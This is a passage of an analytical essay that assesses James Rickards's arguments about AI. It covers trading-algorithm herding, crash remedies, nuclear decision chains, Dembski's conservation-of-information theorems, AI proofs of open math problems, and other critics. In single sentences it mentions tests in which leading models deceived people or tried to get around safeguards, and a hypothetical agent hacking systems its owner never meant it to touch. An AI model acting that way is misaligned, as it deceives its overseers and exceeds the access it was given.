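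A fall in price can grow much larger when traders all follow the same selling rule. Suppose ten funds each cut the price by one percentage point of its starting level when they sell, and bad news knocks the price down by 2%. If every fund sells at a 2% fall, all ten sell and the fall reaches 12%. If instead the first fund sells at 2%, the second at 4%, the third at 6% and so on, only the first sells, because the price stops at 3% down, short of the second fund's limit.

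The funds in the second case differ from one another, but they are no cleverer than those in the first. Their variety helps only while the market can absorb one fund's selling without the price reaching the next fund's limit. If each fund's selling cut the price by two points instead of one, the first sale would take the fall to 4% and trigger the second fund, whose sale would trigger the third. All ten would sell and the price would end up 22% down, exactly as if they had shared one rule.

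Better reasoning might not prevent this either. A fund manager, human or machine, may be sure that stocks are already too cheap and still sell at once, because nine other funds are about to push the price lower. Rickards saw a related problem at LTCM, the hedge fund whose rescue he helped to negotiate. He told Altucher that when prices moved against the fund, its managers said the trade "just got better" and held on. They expected prices to recover eventually, but about $4 billion of capital was not enough to let them wait. They were betting against a panic, which Rickards says computers can't do, and it ruined them. He blames the lack of a good stop-loss, a rule for selling after a set loss. Yet his October 2026 column includes identical stop-losses among the dangers of AI trading. Both can be true, because a rule that protects one fund can make a crash worse when many funds follow it. Assuming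 that what is safe for one fund is safe for the whole market is an example of the fallacy of composition.

That column attributes the danger mostly to the programs being alike. They use the same factors from the same business schools, the same loss limits from the same risk managers and the same news at the same moment. Rickards says that a mixture of cautious, trend-following and contrarian robots might keep a market in rough balance, though he thinks no such mixture exists. If he is right, the market needs more varied programs, which doesn't require anyone to program common sense.

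It is less clear that language models panic as people do. Economists use "herding" both for traders who copy each other and for traders who act alike because they follow similar rules. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), the Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee had language models repeat classic experiments on copying, in which each trader receives a private, imperfect clue to an asset's value and can see what earlier traders did. The models relied more on their own clues and less on the crowd than people do, although they could be led to herd when told to maximize profit.

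This is evidence against Rickards's claim that AI inherits the worst instincts of human traders, but it does much less to answer his point about sameness. The traders in such experiments have different clues, while ten funds that run the same model on the same news have the same clue and can all sell together without copying anyone. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned similarly in April 2025 that wide use of a few models could lead firms to take similar positions and make a shock worse.

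### Which dangers need superintelligence

Rickards has also written about other kinds of danger from AI. In his column of 23 September 2026, he named two AI threats that "stand out": China's use of AI models against the United States, and "rogue AI models that work autonomously to attack us on their own". But in the same column he suspected a campaign for regulation and wrote that the warnings about rogue AI could be "nothing more than a tactic". In October he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of sweeping AI's dangers under the rug, and mentioned documented tests in which leading models had deceived people or tried to get around safeguards.

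Read charitably, Rickards thinks the companies exaggerate a distant danger and play down the ones already here. But he can't list rogue models among the two main threats and also dismiss them as a sales pitch, and a warning can be true even if a company profits from it.

One problem is that Rickards answers several different worries by arguing that superintelligence is impossible. Petrov's false alarm and the ten funds involve misplaced trust, where people give a decision to a system that can't handle it. That danger doesn't require superintelligence, and a less capable system may even be worse. Misuse doesn't require it either. *MoneyGPT* imagines criminals who fake a speech by the head of the Federal Reserve while a Chinese cyber unit floods the market with sell orders, and the September column claims that China has used Anthropic's Claude to help Iran locate American warships. In both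 cases people choose the goal, and the AI only has to be good at one job.

Rickards's argument that superintelligence is impossible might ease some worries about AI acting on its own, but fewer than he suggests. A program does not need great intelligence to do harm that nobody ordered. In 1988 the Morris worm, a graduate student's self-copying program, spread out of control and disabled thousands of computers, though it could not reason at all. An AI agent that breaks into systems its owner never meant it to touch would need real skill at hacking, but not superhuman ability in nearly everything. Only the most extreme scenario, in which AI outwits humanity and takes over the world, plausibly requires superintelligence. If Rickards is right, there is reason to worry less about that scenario, but not about the others.

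### Rickards's remedies

Rickards does not want firms to put AI in sole charge of a portfolio, and he wants exchanges to slow a crash gradually. After 1987, American exchanges adopted circuit breakers, which halt all trading when prices fall too far. He compares this to slamming on the brakes on an icy road instead of tapping them. Under his proposal, once the market was down 5%, the exchange would fill only half of each sell order and queue the rest. At 10% down it would fill a tenth, and at 15% perhaps nothing.

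This would help in the ten-fund example. If the funds sell one after another, the first three deepen the fall from 2% to 5%. The other seven can then sell only half of what they want, so the fall reaches 8.5% instead of 12%. But the other half of their orders is still unsold, and the price will drop again unless buyers turn up. Rickards notes that traders are "highly adaptive", which could also make the limit less effective. A fund that expects to sell only half its order can place one twice as large, or sell before the limit applies.

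He also told Miles Franklin Media that circuit breakers "don't work" in the age of AI, because computers won't use the pause to persuade each other to buy. That seems too strong. In March 2020, when computers already did most of the trading, circuit breakers halted the American stock market four times, and trading resumed the same day each time. His own scheme also depends on someone using the extra time well. A regulator or an exchange would have to impose it, yet he has praised Donald Trump's resistance to AI regulation. His advice to keep 10% of one's money in gold may protect an investor, but it doesn't prevent a crash.

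His chief remedy is to keep AI out of the nuclear "kill chain", the steps from detecting a target to striking it. Few people would disagree. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear use. China is one of the seven. Rickards told Altucher that it is already putting AI in the chain, but he offered no evidence.

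Rickards would allow AI outside the chain as an analyst or "adjunct", though he doubts that even this is safe. Models already advise human strategists, Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), although "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos." When Altucher pointed out that there have always been humans in the middle, Rickards replied that probably no general would overrule the AI. If he is right, an AI that only advises can be nearly as dangerous as one that can launch missiles. VRYAN never controlled a missile, but its output indicated to Soviet intelligence, which already feared an American attack, that one was becoming more likely.

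## Whether the limits are permanent: Dembski's law and other critics

Rickards bases his case against superintelligence on the law of conservation of information as well as on abduction. The law comes mainly from his collaborator William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher. In 2025, Rickards concluded from it that AI "cannot find anything new".

Dembski is also a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that living things show signs of an intelligent cause that unguided evolution can't account for. Rickards doesn't mention this. Dembski's advocacy explains the purpose of his theorems, which he has used mostly against Darwin, but it doesn't affect whether they are correct. Rickards probably has in mind a long 2025 paper by Dembski. According to its subtitle, search processes "only redistribute existing information". In *Nature's Missing Law of Information*, Dembski compares his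 law to the second law of thermodynamics because both state what can't happen.

### A prize in 1,024 boxes

The mathematics is in two earlier papers that Dembski wrote with Robert Marks, an engineer at Baylor University. Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, measure how much help a searcher has had. Suppose a prize is in one of 1,024 boxes and the searcher may open only one. A blind search succeeds with probability p = 1/1,024. Now suppose a hint narrows the choice to two boxes, which raises the probability to q = 1/2. The hint is worth

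log2(q/p) = log2(512) = 9 bits,

where each bit halves the number of boxes left to consider. The whole problem is worth 10 bits, so the searcher needs luck only for the last one.

In *The Search for a Search*, Dembski and Marks (2010) ask how hard it is to find such a hint. Suppose the boxes are divided into 512 pairs, each pair is written on a slip of paper, and the searcher draws a slip at random. Only one slip names the right pair, so the chance of drawing a good hint is 1 in 512, which is p/q. The searcher must then choose between two boxes, so the overall chance is 1/512 × 1/2 = 1/1,024, the same as when opening a box blindly.

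The same limit holds in general. At most a fraction p/q of all possible searches can have a chance of success of q or better. This is because the average chance, counting every search equally, is p, since bad hints cancel out good ones, and a larger fraction would raise that average above p. *The Famine of Forte* (2016) states a similar result in bits, that at most a fraction 2^-b of search strategies give b bits of help. For 9 bits, that is again 1 in 512.

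Dembski's own example, in Intelligent Design the Future's *Bill Dembski Reveals the Hidden Cost of Information* (2026), is an Easter egg hidden in a huge field. Someone guides the searcher to it by saying "warmer" or "colder". But that person must know where the egg is, perhaps from a map, which somebody had to mark correctly. Dembski says that better odds require either knowledge or another improbable event.

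### What counts as new

This doesn't show that AI can't find anything new. The prize was already in its box, so by Rickards's standard finding it only turns up existing information, even if nobody knew where it was. Neptune also existed before astronomers found it in 1846. If "existing information" means everything that is already true, it includes human discoveries too. If it means only what somebody already knows, the theorems don't show that a search is confined to it.

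The difference is especially clear in mathematics. A theorem is in one sense already contained in the axioms, but people can know the axioms for a century without knowing whether a particular statement follows from them.

A searcher can also gain information during the search. One example in Dembski and Marks's 2009 paper is a safe-cracker who works out the combination by listening to the lock's tumblers. Similarly, a scientist gets information from an experiment, and an AI system can get it from a program that checks its proofs. By the 2009 paper's measure, even opening more boxes adds information. Someone who opens 512 of the 1,024 boxes has a 1 in 2 chance of finding the prize, and has gained the same 9 bits as from the hint. Speed alone is of limited help, though, because each further bit requires opening twice as many boxes and hard problems have far too many possibilities to try.

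A good search therefore needs to exploit patterns in the problem. According to the same paper, a method can beat the average on a particular class of problems. The result that no method does better than blind search applies to an average over all possible problems, including those with no pattern, and the problems people care about usually have patterns. A trick that proved one theorem often helps to prove another, and a model trained on thousands of proofs can learn which tricks tend to work.

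Biologists have made a similar objection to Dembski's use of the law. In Panda's Thumb's *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015), the geneticist Joe Felsenstein did not dispute the theorems, but denied that they show evolution does no better than blind search. An earlier post, Panda's Thumb's *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (2009), explains why. On Dembski and Marks's picture, the information already exists in the way an organism's surroundings favor some genes over others, and natural selection moves it into the genes. Evolution can therefore produce eyes without violating conservation of information. Likewise, an AI system may get all its information from text, experiments and proof checkers and still produce a new result.

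### Whether minds are exempt

The mathematics is the same whatever the searcher is made of. A person choosing one of 1,024 boxes has the same 1 in 1,024 chance as a computer, and needs the same 9 bits to raise it to 1 in 2. If the law stops computers from creating knowledge, it should stop people too, unless minds are exempt.

Dembski thinks the limits are permanent. In Intelligent Design the Future's *Irreducible Intelligence*, he says information has only three ultimate sources: front-loading (putting it in at the start), brute chance and "irreducible intelligence". He distinguishes a machine, to which people can delegate decisions, from a conscious mind with purposes of its own. Salvo's *The Law of Conservation of Information* gives the design theorists' reason that an intelligent agent is the only known source of information.

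That is a claim about minds, and the theorems don't prove it. It is also hard to test. If a machine proves a new theorem, a defender of the claim can always say the information came from the people who wrote its training text. But those people also learned from books and teachers, so the defender needs an independent reason to say that they created information while the machine only moved it around.

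Dembski also argues against human-like AI without using the law. Mind Matters' *Information, Evolution & AI* reports his point that Tesla's software needs billions of video frames to learn to drive, whereas people need far less. The difference is real, but it concerns how efficiently machines learn, and engineers may be able to narrow it.

### Open problems in mathematics

Rickards wrote in October 2026 that whatever AI produces comes from existing sources or "is smuggled into the model through the query". Unsolved mathematical problems are a good test of this claim, because a user can't put a proof in the query if no one has found it yet.

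Two weeks before that column, OpenAI had released 372 results on open problems. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, verified the proof. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the paper horribly written, but said it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", unlike the codes researchers had been using.

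Other proofs in the release reused human ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognized one of his favorite tricks, from a paper with Sabine Braun, in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and called the solutions "deeply creative". Rickards could fairly describe this as redistributing existing information, but Sauer says that mathematicians also work by applying a few tricks repeatedly, and neither problem had been solved before.

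Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model produced the 372 results after attempting about 4,000 problems, so it produced nothing publishable on roughly nine in ten. OpenAI counted 63% of the results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Each cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. Only 21% were counterexamples, which a computer might find by trying many cases, and most of the rest were general proofs.

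The run continued after October. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that by early December, AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems in a few months. One was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it in November with the company's internal Claude models.

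These results don't contradict Dembski's theorems, because the models were far from searching blindly. They had a vast amount of mathematical text, a lot of computing power and often a way to check their work. But the results refute Rickards's claim that AI can't find anything new, unless "new" means something that no human mathematician achieves either.

They are weaker evidence about fields where checking is harder. According to Fortune (2026), AI settled the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, in July, and the result was verified by the next morning. A business strategy or a theory of why a war started can take years to test, and the results may never be clear.

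### Puzzles and polluted text

Rickards also cites *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Apple researchers. They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle and made each one steadily harder. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 3 disks need 7, 10 need 1,023 and 15 need 32,767. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles were hard enough. They also wrote less reasoning as they neared that point, and giving them the correct procedure didn't help.

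Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote with Claude, partly as a joke. He pointed out that the longest answers wouldn't fit within the models' output limits. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and the researchers had marked the models wrong for not solving them. When he asked the models for a short program to print the Hanoi moves, they wrote one.

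The output limit can't explain every failure, since some models failed at around ten disks, when the full answer would have fitted easily. The Apple paper is therefore decent evidence that the models of early 2025 were unreliable at long, repetitive procedures, but it doesn't show a limit on computers, because a few lines of ordinary code solve the Tower of Hanoi.

Rickards's other supporting argument is that AI output is polluting the text developers use to train new models, so that "the machines are getting dumber not smarter". This argument draws on a real effect. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that when they trained a model on another model's output, trained a third on the second's, and so on, the rare cases disappeared and the text eventually turned into nonsense.

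But developers don't have to throw away the old text each time. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that error grows far less if each generation's output is added to the original data. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data n times multiplies the original error by n. If the data accumulate, the error is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² times the original, a sum that stays below 1.65 however large n gets. Their experiments with small language models were consistent with this result.

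Rickards concedes that "careful curation" would solve the problem, but says it takes so many experts that AI loses much of its value. This is a fair worry for history or politics, but in mathematics and programming a computer can keep only the good answers for training. The models have also improved a great deal since he wrote that they were getting dumber.

### Critics who want a different machine

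Many critics agree with Rickards that language models lack something important, but most of the best-known ones don't conclude that the limits are permanent. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks need explicit rules and a model of the world to reason reliably. He wants engineers to combine the two approaches, and expects that machines will eventually match people. In 2025 he argued that language models which run code were already moving toward this combination. The same could be said of models that use Lean, so the proofs of 2026 support Marcus's proposed remedy, even though they are some evidence against his pessimism about language models.

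Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, left Meta to found a company that builds "world models", systems that learn how things behave from video and other sensory data. He considers language models a dead end for reaching human-level AI. One of his arguments is that errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 0.1%, this probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and under 1% for 5,000.

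The formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. Current models often notice their own errors, and a proof checker catches others. Aaronson (2026) says in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean code. A proof that long would have almost no chance of succeeding if errors accumulated uncorrected. LeCun may still be right about robots and the physical world, where there is often no checker.

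The parrots in Aaronson's ironic title come from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues, who called a language model a "stochastic parrot" because it strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Bender and Alexander Koller had argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means, but they left room for systems that also learn from something besides text. A new proof shows that doubts about a model's understanding are a poor guide to what it can do, though it doesn't settle what, if anything, the model understands.

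Felin and Holweg, in *Theory Is All You Need*, come closest to Rickards. They reject the idea that human thought is a kind of computation, and call AI "largely backward-looking and imitative". They argue that people can form a theory that goes against the available data and then run experiments to produce new data. Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. A forecaster in the 1890s who relied on the record of failures and the opinion of eminent scientists would have called it hopeless, but the Wright brothers had a theory of what was going wrong and built a wind tunnel to test it.

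AI has since contradicted expert opinion in at least one field. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes roughly n^ω steps, and computer scientists had long wanted to know the smallest possible value of ω. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues' "extreme confidence" that it was 2. In November OpenAI's AI proved that it is 9/4. A system that could only repeat the prevailing view would not have done that. However, the proof didn't require building experimental equipment such as a wind tunnel, and Felin and Holweg say only that human theorizing is "not easily replicable" by machines, not that machines could never replicate it.

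Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and set no ceiling on its abilities. But they think people and organizations will adapt slowly, so AI's effects will take longer to arrive. They also see "a growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve.

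| | What is missing | Can engineers supply it? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickards | Abduction, common sense, the ability to create information | No, on any computer | People trusting AI in markets and nuclear crises |
| Marcus | Explicit reasoning and a model of the world | Yes, by combining methods | Unreliable systems and disinformation |
| LeCun | Knowledge of the physical world, planning | Yes, with a different design | A few companies controlling AI |
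| Bender | A link between words and meaning | Not with text alone | People mistaking fluent text for understanding; bias |
| Felin and Holweg | Theories that go beyond the data | Not easily | Replacing human judgment in uncertain decisions |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Success at open-ended tasks | They set no limit | A society unprepared for AI's effects |

Marcus and LeCun therefore support only part of Rickards's argument. If they are right about language models, the trillion dollars he expects the industry to waste may have gone into the wrong design. But they want to build a design that works, and if either of them succeeds, Rickards will be wrong about superintelligence whatever the limits of language models.
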